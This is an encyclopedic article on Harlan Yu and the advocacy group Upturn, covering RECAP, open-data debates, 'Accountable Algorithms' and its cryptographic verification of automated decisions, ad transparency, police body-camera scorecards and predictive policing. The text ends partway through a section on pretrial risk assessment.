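# Harlan Yu and Upturn on civil rights and algorithmic accountability

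## Harlan Yu's career and the founding of Upturn

Harlan Yu is a computer scientist who co-founded Upturn, a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and led it until 2026. Upturn studies how people are affected when employers, landlords, lenders, police departments and welfare agencies rely on new technology, and it works with civil rights groups to change the results. Much of its work concerns automated decision systems, which are software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, search or pay benefits to. Even people who distrust these systems disagree about whether publishing how a system works makes anyone answerable for it, whether police should use certain tools under rules or give them up, and who has to show that software sorts job applicants or benefit claimants fairly.

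Yu has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and a doctorate in computer science from Princeton. According to Upturn's biography of him, he has worked in engineering and public policy at Google, as a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil liberties group), and at the US Department of Labor. Before Upturn, he worked mostly on open government, consumer privacy and electronic voting. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists him as a non-residential fellow.

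### RECAP and the price of court records

The US federal courts sell electronic copies of their records through a service called PACER, which charged 8 cents a page in 2009. The blog post *PACER, Meet RECAP* (2009) argued that this fee made it harder for Americans to know what their courts were doing. For someone studying the courts in bulk, ten thousand filings of twenty pages each would have cost $16,000.

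Yu, then a doctoral student, built a way around the fee with Steve Schultze and Timothy B. Lee, under the computer scientist Ed Felten. They released it on August 14, 2009, as RECAP, which is PACER spelled backwards. RECAP is a browser extension that lets users share the documents they buy (Free Law Project, 2009). When a user buys a document from PACER, the extension sends a copy to a public archive. When another user looks for the same document, the extension points to the free copy, so only the first user has to pay (Princeton CITP, *RECAP*, 2009).

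In a blog post that Princeton Alumni Weekly quoted, Yu argued that copyright law "expressly places government works in the public domain." This applies most clearly to judges' opinions and orders, since private lawyers write many of the other filings.

RECAP did not change PACER's prices, and its archive could hold only what some user had already bought, but it lasted. Free Law Project (2014), a nonprofit, joined Princeton in running it, and Lissner (2017), in *The Next Version of RECAP is Now Live*, reported that it had gathered information about tens of millions of documents. The Firefox version now has only 2,627 users, according to Free Law Project's listing, but a pooled archive doesn't need many contributors if some of them are lawyers who buy records often.

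### Open data without open government

RECAP rested on a belief, which Yu shared with many programmers at the time, that outsiders would find good uses for public records if computers could process them. He had made this case in a 2009 article with David Robinson, William Zeller and Felten, which urged the government to publish structured, machine-readable data. Three years later, he and Robinson, a lawyer by training, were worried about what had become of the idea. "'Open' can mean so many different things," Yu told Truthout.

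In *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"* (2012), Yu and Robinson argued that the phrase "open government data" was ambiguous because it combined two ideas with different histories. "Open government" came out of American newspaper editors' fight against official secrecy in the 1950s, which led to the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, and it meant disclosures that officials might prefer to avoid. "Open data" came from science, where NASA's satellite agreements of the 1970s already required partners to share their data, and it meant information in a form that other people could reuse. The combined phrase could mean politically important information in any format, or conveniently formatted information of no political importance.

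They gave the example of Hungary, where Budapest and Szeged published machine-readable transit schedules that let Google Maps plan bus journeys in either city. The data was open and came from government, but it did nothing to check a national government that, in a phrase they quoted, was "sliding into authoritarianism."

Yu and Robinson thought the confusion had costs closer to home. President Obama's Open Government Directive of 2009 told each federal agency to publish at least three "high-value" datasets, and a dataset could qualify by creating economic opportunity. Many agencies posted material that was already online somewhere else. Beth Noveck, who had run the initiative, later called "open government" a bad choice of name, because people kept assuming it meant transparency about government. (One can see why they did.)

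Yu and Robinson proposed asking separately how easily outsiders can reuse the data and what the disclosure is for. They placed each disclosure on one scale from "inert" to "adaptable" and on another from better services to public accountability. A bus timetable and a campaign-finance database might both be highly adaptable but sit at opposite ends of the second scale. Yu and Robinson conceded that blurring the two questions could sometimes help, since a government might put its contracts online to attract bidders and find that it had exposed corruption. But they feared that the blurring would more often let officials take credit for accountability they had not delivered.

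Two replies appeared in the same journal. Jeremy Weinstein and Joshua Goldstein, in *The Benefits of a Big Tent*, agreed that the concept had become "vogue but vague" but saw advantages in a broad coalition. Tiago Peixoto, in *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, accepted the core analysis but objected that it stopped too early. Peixoto argued that disclosure leads to accountability only under certain conditions, including publicity, which means the information reaches the public, and political agency, which means people have some way to act on it.

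Peixoto's objection seems the more damaging, because Yu and Robinson had treated accountability as depending largely on which facts are released. If Peixoto is right, even full disclosure of party finances changes little in a country where newspapers can't report on them and voters can't remove anyone from office. The same doubt applies to publishing the workings of an algorithm, a problem Yu later addressed as a co-author of the 2017 law review article "Accountable Algorithms".

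### From Robinson + Yu to Upturn

Upturn says it began in 2011, but it first operated under its founders' names. In a February 2014 report, the National Consumer Law Center (2014), which advocates for low-income consumers, thanked Robinson, Yu and Aaron Rieke "of Robinson & Yu, LLC" for their expertise. The firm was still publishing as "Robinson + Yu" that October, but a year later it was publishing as Upturn. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body that counted Upturn as a partner, listed it as a nonprofit. The Ford Foundation supported its 2014 study of credit scoring, and Upturn later co-led a MacArthur Foundation project on pretrial risk assessment, which scores arrested people on how likely they are to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial.

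The firm moved toward civil rights work during its consulting years. In early 2014 the White House was conducting a 90-day review of "big data", and civil rights organisations wanted a say in it. Robinson, Yu and Rieke served as technical advisors to a coalition of fourteen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. On February 27 the coalition released its *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. According to the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), no national civil rights organisations had spoken publicly before about what privacy and big data meant for communities of color and women.

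The signatories asked for five things:

- an end to "high-tech profiling", with clear limits on surveillance tools and audits of their use
- fairness in automated decisions about jobs, health, education and lending
- search warrants and other independent oversight of law enforcement
- more control for individuals over what companies collect about them and pass on
- a right for people to see and correct the data behind important decisions about them

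The demand for fairness mattered most for Upturn's later work. The coalition wanted computerised decisions judged by their "impact on real people", and it warned that a system that doesn't account for existing disparities can easily reinforce them. This rules out the common defence that software cannot discriminate if it isn't given anyone's race. It does not settle how much unequal impact is too much, or who should measure it. The signatories said only that independent review and other remedies "may be necessary". Five years later, EPIC's *Over 40 Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Call on Congress* (2019) announced a joint letter asking that any federal privacy law be consistent with the principles.

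### What the 2014 report added

These principles were general, and policymakers asked for cases. Robinson, Yu and Rieke supplied them in September 2014 in Robinson + Yu's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, which covered insurance, credit, hiring, policing and government databases. Their best-measured case was E-Verify, the federal service that tells employers whether a new hire may legally work in the United States. A government-funded study found that it wrongly failed to confirm 0.2% of citizens, 0.9% of permanent residents and 5.4% of other authorised noncitizens, 27 times the citizens' rate. This gap could arise without anyone intending it, for instance because government databases cut long names short in different ways, so the records don't match.

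US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face but lacks sufficient justification.

Hiring shows the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer that marks down applicants for being Black is engaging in disparate treatment. Kenexa, a hiring analytics firm, asked applicants for call-center and fast-food jobs how long they would travel to work, and gave lower scores for longer commutes. That rule doesn't use race, but where jobs are far from segregated Black neighborhoods, it will turn away more Black applicants, which may amount to disparate impact. Another firm, Evolv, left distance out of its scores for this reason.

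The justification for preferring applicants with short commutes is that they do seem to stay in the job longer, and turnover is expensive. Robinson, Yu and Rieke granted that this prediction might be accurate but asked whether the preference was fair, since it disadvantages people who live far from the jobs. Barocas and Selbst (2015) argued more generally in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or reflect biases widespread in society. Better prediction doesn't fix this, because the bias may be part of what makes the prediction accurate.

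The three authors were more hopeful about police technology than Upturn's later work might suggest. They wrote that body-worn cameras could promote accountability, and cited Rialto, California, where complaints against police fell 88% after half of the 54 uniformed officers began wearing them. They acknowledged that nobody had yet studied the cameras systematically. They also described software that maps likely crime locations as "highly effective", but warned that police find more crime where they patrol more, which can bias where the software sends them next. For most police technology, they recommended openness and rules. Upturn later wrote to the ethics board of Axon, a police technology company, with serious concerns about adding real-time face recognition to body cameras.

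### Credit scores and payday loans

Two studies of consumer finance followed, differing in both subject and method. Robinson + Yu published *Knowing the Score* (2014) under the firm's name, though Upturn's website now credits it to Rieke alone. It covered "alternative data", the information lenders might use to judge people whose credit files are too thin to produce an ordinary score. The main finding was that the label covered two very different kinds of data. Records of regular bill payments looked likely to help many people get mainstream credit. No public evidence established that "fringe" data, such as how fast a person scrolls through a lender's website, was either predictive or fair.

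The favorable half of that finding relied on a 2012 study by the Policy and Economic Research Council, a think tank that the firm had elsewhere described as industry-funded. In more than four million credit files, adding bill payments made over 80% of the previously unscorable thin files scorable, and 64% of people with thin files moved up a credit tier. Outsiders could not reproduce these results because the data was proprietary. The National Consumer Law Center, which had thanked the firm months earlier, opposed full reporting of utility bills, arguing that it would hurt poor customers who put off paying winter heating bills because state law protects them from a shutoff. Robinson + Yu concluded that the benefits of full reporting would probably outweigh the risks if states adjusted their consumer protections at the same time.

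The firm also admitted that outsiders could not tell why one person saw an online advertisement and another did not, so they could not measure how companies were using credit data to aim their marketing. A year later, Rieke and Logan Koepke studied lead generators, companies that collect the details of people who want a loan and sell that information to lenders and others. In Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), they took up a question that outsiders could answer: whether lead generators were advertising in states that ban or tightly restrict payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive.

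To find out, the researchers ran searches such as "need money to pay rent" on Google and Bing from internet addresses in states with strong payday lending laws, including Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont. Payday ads from lead generators appeared in every state they tried. They clicked through and entered test data with matching local addresses, which the sites almost always accepted. The researchers acknowledged that they never completed a loan application because they lacked valid bank details, so the test showed illegal solicitation more clearly than illegal lending.

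Google announced a ban on payday loan ads on May 11, 2016, to take effect on July 13. Graff (2016) presented the ban in *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products* as part of the company's effort against harmful advertising. Rieke wrote in *Google was right to get tough on payday loan ads* that Upturn belonged to a coalition that worked with Google on the policy and that its findings "helped spark the conversation". He had an interest in crediting Upturn, but Fortune (2016) also cited Upturn's findings in its story on the ban. However, Facebook had already banned such ads in August 2015, two months before Upturn published. Rieke considered Google's ban a partial fix because most payday loans still came from physical stores.

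### Later work and the change of director

After 2015 Upturn expanded its work to tenant screening, hiring software, online ad discrimination and the systems states use to decide on Medicaid and other benefits. Yu concentrated on policing, especially body-worn cameras and mobile device forensic tools, which police use to copy and search the data on phones. Upturn's description of itself also changed. *Grounds for Optimism about Grounds for Optimism* (Robinson, 2017) lists Robinson as cofounder and principal of a "think tank" working toward a "more inclusive and humane digital future". Upturn (2025) described itself as "fighting for racial, economic, and social justice through the lens of technology".

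That later description comes from the October 8, 2025 announcement that Yu planned to step down the following June. In it, Yu recalled that in 2011 he and his colleagues were only beginning to see how new technologies shaped people's everyday lives. On April 17, 2026, Upturn (2026) named Tina M. Park as his successor, starting May 11. Park is a sociologist with a doctorate from Brown University who led inclusive research and design at the Partnership on AI and more recently contributed to a project at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In the announcement of her appointment, she spoke of "the devastating consequences of the unchecked uses of technology". Yu is now a US member of the board of the FrameWorks Institute, a group of social scientists and communications specialists.

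## Whether disclosure makes automated decisions accountable

Yu and Robinson warned in 2012 that a government could publish plenty of data without becoming any more accountable. With five co-authors, they raised a similar doubt about software in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017). They disputed the view, which they called dominant in the legal literature, that transparency would solve the problems with automated decisions, and argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The cryptographic method they proposed came from the 2015 Princeton dissertation of Joshua Kroll, the first author.

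### Four limits of published code

Some secrecy is legitimate. The Internal Revenue Service may choose which tax returns to audit by looking for signs associated with past evasion, and if it published those signs, evaders would avoid them. A lender's scoring formula may be a trade secret, and the law sometimes forbids publishing the medical or financial records behind a decision.

Code is also hard to assess unless its designers built it for review. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it, and a theorem in computer science shows that no method can determine how every possible program will behave. Engineers get around this by designing a program so that they can prove a particular fact about it, such as which users can see which data. Reading the code helps even less with machine learning, because the code sets out how the system learns from examples but doesn't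 contain the rule it learned.

When a program makes random choices, people can't tell from its code whether an official manipulated the outcome. A lottery program can be fair as written, but each run gives a different result, so an official can run it many times and announce the result he likes.

Finally, a system that keeps changing, such as a search engine that learns from its users' clicks, may be different by the time outsiders have studied the disclosed version.

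The case for secrecy seems weaker than the rest, because it depends on how easily people can fake what the system measures. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that people are less likely to game a measure that is hard to change, such as annual income. Publishing a benefits formula based on income and household size would do little harm. The other limits of disclosure apply to public formulas too, but they show only that publishing code isn't enough, which is all Kroll and colleagues claimed. In a 2016 summary of their argument, they proposed design changes that would supplement transparency and make it more effective.

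### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Their first goal was procedural regularity, which means that an agency decides every case under the same rule, fixed in advance. The hard part is convincing outsiders of this while keeping the rule secret.

They started with the cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a digital file. The agency publishes the code and keeps the file and an opening key to itself. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the agency can't find a different file and key that fit the same code. If the agency later gives a judge the file and key, the judge can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the agency made the commitment.

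A commitment alone leaves a gap, because an agency could seal up gibberish, or refuse to produce the key when a court asks for it. So the agency adds a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Before it knows whose cases it will decide, the agency publishes A, a commitment to its decision rule.
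2. For each case, it publishes B, a commitment to the person's data, and C, a commitment to the outcome.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C.

An agency can seal its rule, the data and the outcome in cryptographic commitments, and prove that applying the rule to the data produces that outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the agency used one rule for everybody. A court can still order the agency to open the commitments later.

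*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how many current systems let anyone check a calculation without seeing it. The prover writes the calculation as layers of arithmetic, encodes the layers as polynomials and commits to the secret numbers. The checker then picks random points, and the prover has to supply values at those points that are consistent from the output back to the input. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a prover who altered a step would almost certainly get caught. Random masks keep the secret numbers hidden.

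Lottery software also needs to compute all its random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed, so that anyone who has the seed can repeat the run exactly. But someone could choose a seed that produces the result they want. Kroll and colleagues suggested creating the seed by combining a number that the agency commits to far in advance, a number from a public ceremony or a trusted outsider, and something unique to each applicant. If at least one contributor chooses at random, and nobody can change a contribution after seeing the others, nobody can control the result.

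### A visa lottery with ten applicants

"Accountable Algorithms" uses the Diversity Visa Lottery as an example. The State Department uses the lottery to offer 50,000 green cards a year to people from countries that are underrepresented among immigrants to the United States. Software puts each country's applicants in random order and takes names from the top, and officials then screen the winners for eligibility. Some applicants suspect favoritism, and winners can face reprisals from people who see winning as evidence of secretly working for the US government. The first results reported for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management.

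The department can't settle these doubts by publishing everything. Applicants don't want others to know they applied, and the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw.

A toy version shows how the redesign would work. Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, apply for three visas. The rule is to multiply each person's number by a seed, divide by 11 and keep the remainder. The three people with the lowest remainders get visas. (Because 11 is prime, any seed from 1 to 10 gives ten different remainders.) Before applications open, the department seals this rule and a secret number, say 4. When applications close, it seals the numbered list of applicants. Then someone at a public ceremony draws one of ten numbered balls and gets a 3. The seed is 4 + 3 = 7. If the sum were more than 10, the seed would be the sum minus 10.

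| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

Applicants 8, 5 and 2 win. The department publishes a proof that these are the winners the sealed rule gives when run on the sealed list with the sealed number and the public ball. A real draw would use a cryptographic formula and a much longer seed, but the steps would be the same.

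Suppose an official wants applicant 6 to win. With the old software, he could rerun the draw until that happened. Applicant 6 has a 3-in-10 chance in each run, so the chance of at least one win in ten runs is about 97%. The redesign prevents this and some other tricks, but not all of them.

| What the official tries | Does the proof catch it? |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the draw until 6 wins | Yes. Only seed 7 fits the sealed number and the ball. |
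| Announcing 6 in place of 8 | Yes. The sealed rule doesn't give that result. |
| Changing the rule after seeing who applied | Yes. The new rule doesn't match the commitment. |
| Renumbering the applicants after the ceremony | Yes, if the department sealed the list first. |
| Leaving out a real applicant | Only if applicants can check that the sealed list includes them. |
| Sealing a rule that favors 6 from the start | Not until a court or auditor opens the commitment. |
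| Adding invented applicants before sealing the list | No. |
| Turning away a winner at the eligibility screening | No. The proof covers only the draw. |

Invented applicants are a serious problem. If the official adds five of them to the ten real ones, a fair draw will pick at least one about 74% of the time, and he can give that visa to anyone he likes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and pointed to research on secure voting for ways to prevent it.

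Wrong data causes the same problem outside lotteries. An agency that seals the wrong income for a benefits claimant can truthfully prove that it applied its rule to that figure. Such a proof would also have certified any E-Verify errors caused by mismatched records.

### Whether a verified rule is a fair one

Kroll and colleagues conceded that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. For example, a state could prove that it had applied the same benefits formula to everyone, even if the formula was cruel.

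However, they argued that the same tools can check some of a rule's substance. A regulator could write a public test program that takes a lender's formula, reruns each application with the applicant's gender reversed, and reports whether any score changes. The lender could then prove that its secret formula passes the test. It could also prove that the formula never uses an applicant's religion.

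Such tests are useful only if they rely on a good definition of fairness. Kenexa's preference for applicants with short commutes would pass a test that reversed each applicant's race, even though it may have a disparate impact. The authors knew that ignoring a trait such as race is not enough. They described a stronger standard, under which similar people have similar chances of each outcome, but left the choice of standard to policymakers. Someone would still have to decide which people count as similar.

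They also gave a legal reason for making that choice early. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it discards results for that reason. The Court did not object to designing a test for fairness beforehand. An agency that finds a racial gap after running its software might face the same obstacle New Haven did.

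For the law professor Frank Pasquale, starting at the design stage is still too late. His *Odd Numbers*, in Real Life, doesn't discuss the 2017 article, but his complaint applies to it. He thought that work on algorithmic accountability was skipping the question of "whether these tools should be developed and deployed at all". When researchers found that face recognition worked badly on Black faces, some tried to improve it, but Pasquale doubted that anyone should want police to match every face to a name. He included himself in the criticism because, in a 2016 talk on Uber, he had concentrated on making drivers' ratings fairer and played down how closely firms watch their workers.

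A proof that a face recognition system treats all races alike would not answer Pasquale's first point. But a legislature that limits what a system may do needs a way to check that agencies obey, and proofs could help. His other point is harder to answer. He used the legal scholar Edward Rubin's definition of accountability, which requires that someone be able to demand an explanation and then reward or punish. Cryptography supplies evidence but not the power to act on it, much as Peixoto had said of open data. Kroll and colleagues relied on courts and other overseers for that power.

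Defenders of transparency object more directly that proving an agency followed its rule doesn't tell a woman who loses her benefits what the rule was or why it went against her. Danielle Citron and Pasquale had written in 2014 that "transparency of scoring systems is essential", a line that Kroll and colleagues quoted. The AI Now Institute, a research group, urged agencies to avoid systems that outsiders can't examine, according to its *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*. The institute's cofounder Kate Crawford wanted algorithmic decisions to carry the same due process protections as human ones, and said that agencies can disclose a good deal about a system's performance without releasing its code.

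The defenders of transparency seem to be right about public benefits. The visa lottery, the best example in "Accountable Algorithms", doesn't count against them, because Congress wrote its rule into a public statute. The example combines a public rule with a proof that the rule was followed, which is much easier to defend than offering the proof in place of disclosure.

### What proofs cost, and who uses them

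Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications, and they still are for language models. Sanjaya and colleagues tested an existing system on a machine with 192 processor cores. The system took 147.7 seconds to prove a run of 64 tokens (word fragments) by GPT-2, a small language model. The same machine could compute the run in 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long as the computation. Sanjaya and colleagues made the proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that processors can work on at once.

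Proving a run takes longer for bigger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an overview of such proof systems, gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 2.2 seconds per image for a much smaller image classifier. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), one system took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. That paper also presents a lighter protocol, which commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds. But its proofs include some of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the learned rule, so they reveal part of the secret rule.

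A certificate for the model itself may be more practical than a proof for every answer. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of a language model's training in 41 to 59 seconds, however many steps the training took, and an auditor can check the certificate in under half a second. Sanjaya and colleagues note that a company could also prove that it is running a model that passed a fairness check and hasn't swapped in another. Such swaps have happened with voting software, where some US jurisdictions have run an updated version in place of the certified one.

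Hardly anyone seems to use these proofs outside research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in operation, found that none of the four vendors it covered offered them, and it rated the technique "Requires R&D". No government agency appears to use them for decisions about people either. The computation required can't fully explain this, since a lottery or a points-based benefits formula needs far less arithmetic than GPT-2. A more likely explanation is that nobody has pressed agencies to use them.

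### The disclosure Upturn asked for

Upturn's own staff gave much the same explanation. In 2018 Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, wrote that procedural regularity was "not yet commonly deployed". They expected such techniques to stay in the lab until civil society made a clearer case for them. Yu was not an author of this report, which Upturn produced with the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. It dealt mainly with what outsiders can do about systems already in use, and compared six methods:

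- **Journalism** can reveal that a system exists and what it is for.
- **Qualitative research**, such as interviews and observation, can show how staff actually use a system.
- **Legal process** can force out documents, though claims of trade secrecy often protect code and training data.
- **Black box testing** means varying what goes into a system and comparing what comes out.
- **Examining training data** can show whom the data leaves out.
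- **Code review** works best when the reviewer has a precise question and a standard to judge the answer by.

The Volkswagen scandal shows how black box testing and code review can work together. US regulators knew from road tests that the company's diesel cars emitted illegal amounts of nitrogen oxides, but the tests couldn't show that this was intentional. Researchers pieced together the engine software, with help from online forums for car hobbyists, and found the section that gave strong evidence of deliberate cheating. The road tests had found the harm without the company's help and given investigators something to look for in the code, though Kroll and colleagues may be right that black box testing is the least powerful way to verify a system.

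Rieke and colleagues concluded that scrutiny "doesn't have to be sophisticated to be successful". The public often first needs to know that a system exists, what it is for and what data it uses, and even this information can be hard to get. When journalism students at the University of Maryland asked all 50 states for records about algorithms in criminal justice, most refused, though one handed over the source code of a tool for predicting reoffending. Rieke and colleagues recommended testing whether right-to-information laws could get better results, and considering laws that would require some systems to be auditable. Upturn later used public records requests to study police searches of phones.

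In the same year, Upturn studied a private company, Facebook, which had promised to make every ad on its platform visible to anyone who wanted to examine it. *Leveling the platform*, co-written by Miranda Bogen, compared this promise with the company's plans. Upturn's researchers examined the planned interface, parts of which Facebook was piloting in Canada, tested Facebook's advertising tools, read the technical documents and legal terms, and interviewed likely users. They found that the plans fell short of the promise and called on Facebook to fulfill it in full.

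They argued that civil rights groups could use an archive of all ads to check housing and credit ads for illegal discrimination, and that consumer protection authorities could use it to look for advertisers who prey on vulnerable people. An archive limited to political ads would be of little use to either. It would also depend on Facebook recognizing political ads correctly. ProPublica found clearly political ads that the company had not labeled, including some from Senator Kamala Harris. Facebook suspended political ads in the United States after the November 2020 election. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only political ads then ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Researchers could have found these in an archive of all ads, however they were labeled.

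Facebook's parent company, Meta, has not met the full demand. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2025) was still asking the company to publish every category that advertisers use to target each ad. In Brazil, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, people can view most nonpolitical ads only while they are running and can't extract them systematically. Even a complete record of advertisers' choices would leave out ad delivery, the platform's choice of which users in the advertiser's selected audience see an ad.

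The European Union went further and legally required disclosure about political ads. Meta responded by ending political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025, blaming the regulation's "unworkable requirements".

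## Whether police technology should be regulated or withdrawn

Upturn began its work on policing in the hope that good rules could make new technology protect the people police stop and film. By 2020 it was arguing against letting police have one common tool at all. Yu took part in both efforts, though others at Upturn wrote much of what it published in between.

### Grading the rules for body cameras

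US police departments adopted body-worn cameras quickly after high-profile incidents in Ferguson, Staten Island, Baltimore and elsewhere. Upturn's *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2017) warned that the cameras might make police more accountable or simply intensify surveillance, depending on how departments used the footage. Upturn had coordinated a set of civil rights principles for the cameras, which 34 organisations endorsed. From 2015 it worked with the Leadership Conference to grade departments' policies against them. Route Fifty's *Updated Body Camera Policy Scorecard Shows Very Little Progress Being Made* (2017) listed the eight criteria, which ask whether a department:

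- makes its policy easy for the public to find
- limits officers' discretion over when to record
- addresses personal privacy
- stops officers from viewing footage before they file a report
- limits how long it keeps footage
- protects footage against tampering and misuse
- lets people who file complaints see the footage
- limits biometric technology such as face recognition

The Washington Examiner's *Civil rights group* (2016) reported that none of the 50 departments fully met all eight criteria and only 13 met more than two. Ferguson and Fresno met none. "Accountability is far from automatic," Yu said in the Leadership Conference's *Scorecard of 50 Local Police Body Camera Programs Shows Nationwide Failure* (2016).

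The next edition covered 75 departments. Only four expressly let people filing complaints view all the relevant footage, and only seven put any limit on face recognition, according to the Leadership Conference's *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*. Of the 51 departments graded before, 26 kept the same scores, 18 improved slightly and seven got worse. The grades measure written policies, so a department could score well and still ignore its own rules.

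Upturn and the Leadership Conference gave special attention to when officers may watch their footage. No department always required officers to write their reports before watching. The two groups proposed "clean reporting", in which an officer writes an initial report from memory, then watches the footage and files a supplement.

Suppose an officer shoots a man and says he saw a gun, and the video shows something dark in the man's hand for half a second. If the officer writes his report before watching the video, investigators can compare his memory with it. Otherwise, they can't separate what he saw at the time from what he learned from the video. Yu said it was "both common sense and common practice" to question eyewitnesses before showing them footage, and that officers should meet the same standard.

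Some officers want to watch first because they fear inconsistencies, as Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, noted. That fear is reasonable, since a defense lawyer can present an honest lapse of memory as a lie. But clean reporting gives the officer a place to correct the mistake, and Farber (2024), in *Write Before You Watch*, also favors it. Nor is the footage neutral. People judge video from an officer's body less harshly than video from a dashboard, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Body Cams Give Police an Unintended Break?*

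The evidence that cameras change what police do is mixed. Robinson, Yu and Rieke had cited the fall in complaints in Rialto, a small California department, and a 2015 study found that cameras there also cut use of force by 50%. A field study in Las Vegas was also favorable. But when Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a trial with 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., they found no statistically significant effect on complaints or use of force. Reason's *Body Cameras* cites research in which force fell only when officers had little discretion to turn the cameras on or off, which might explain some of the difference. This research supports one of Upturn's criteria, but none of these studies tested the other seven.

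### Forecasts built on police records

Upturn was more skeptical of software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Its 2016 report *Stuck in a Pattern*, whose lead author was Robinson and which Yu did not co-write, found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used such software and 11 more were considering it.

Its central objection was that police data record what police do about crime, and only indirectly how much crime there is. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offenses a month, and each patrol car finds 10 of them. If the department sends four cars to the first neighborhood and two to the second, it will record 40 offenses in the first and 20 in the second. Software that assigns cars in proportion to recorded crime will then send four and two again. The forecast will look correct every month, even though the neighborhoods have the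 same amount of crime.

The objection is weaker for burglary or robbery, where police usually learn of the crime from a victim. But some people are less willing than others to call the police. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing* (2016), 17 advocacy groups said that data on reported crimes and emergency calls are also "profoundly limited and biased."

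PredPol, a leading vendor, replied that its software used no data on race, which it said eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations found in rival systems (The Markup, 2021). The 2014 civil rights principles had rejected this defense. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. A deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, where police had stopped using the software, called this pattern "bias-by-proxy". The pattern alone doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, since those areas may also have had more crime.

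*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham preferred correcting biased police data to rejecting it. Correcting the data would require an independent measure of how much crime the police had missed.

The software also had a poor record in practice. In Upturn's *Predictive Policing Is Happening Now*, Robinson wrote that he knew of only two rigorous, independent US studies, both from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One found that Chicago's list of high-risk people did not appear to have reduced gun violence. The other found no statistical evidence that a program in Shreveport, Louisiana, had reduced crime. Several studies by developers of such tools did find benefits.

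The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Police had not patrolled the predicted locations, so patrols can't have deterred the predicted crimes. But any given type of crime is rare in a particular place on a particular day, and a low hit rate would matter less if it were well above that of an ordinary crime map.

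Despite all this, Upturn did not ask police to stop using the technology. It recommended independent testing, data that reflected more of what communities cared about, public debate, and informed public approval before deployment. In another Upturn piece, *Predictive Policing Isn't About the Future*, Koepke described current practice as "the policing status quo, cast in a new name," but also accepted that the technology could have better uses.

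The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, attacked Upturn in *Predictive Policing* (2016), arguing that reforms "only legitimize" the technology. It complained that Upturn had consulted police sources but hardly any residents. It also objected to giving police public health data and surveys of crime victims, which police might use against the people described in them.

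The coalition had the stronger argument about forecasting software, since Upturn's own evidence gave cities little reason to keep it. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. The company behind PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

### Risk scores after bail reform

Pretrial risk assessments are harder to reject, because a judge has to decide whether to release an arrested person even when there is no score. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), argued that scores based on old cases will overstate risk once bail reform starts to work. Upturn wrote in its summary that the tools would "blindly predict such risks remain as high as ever".

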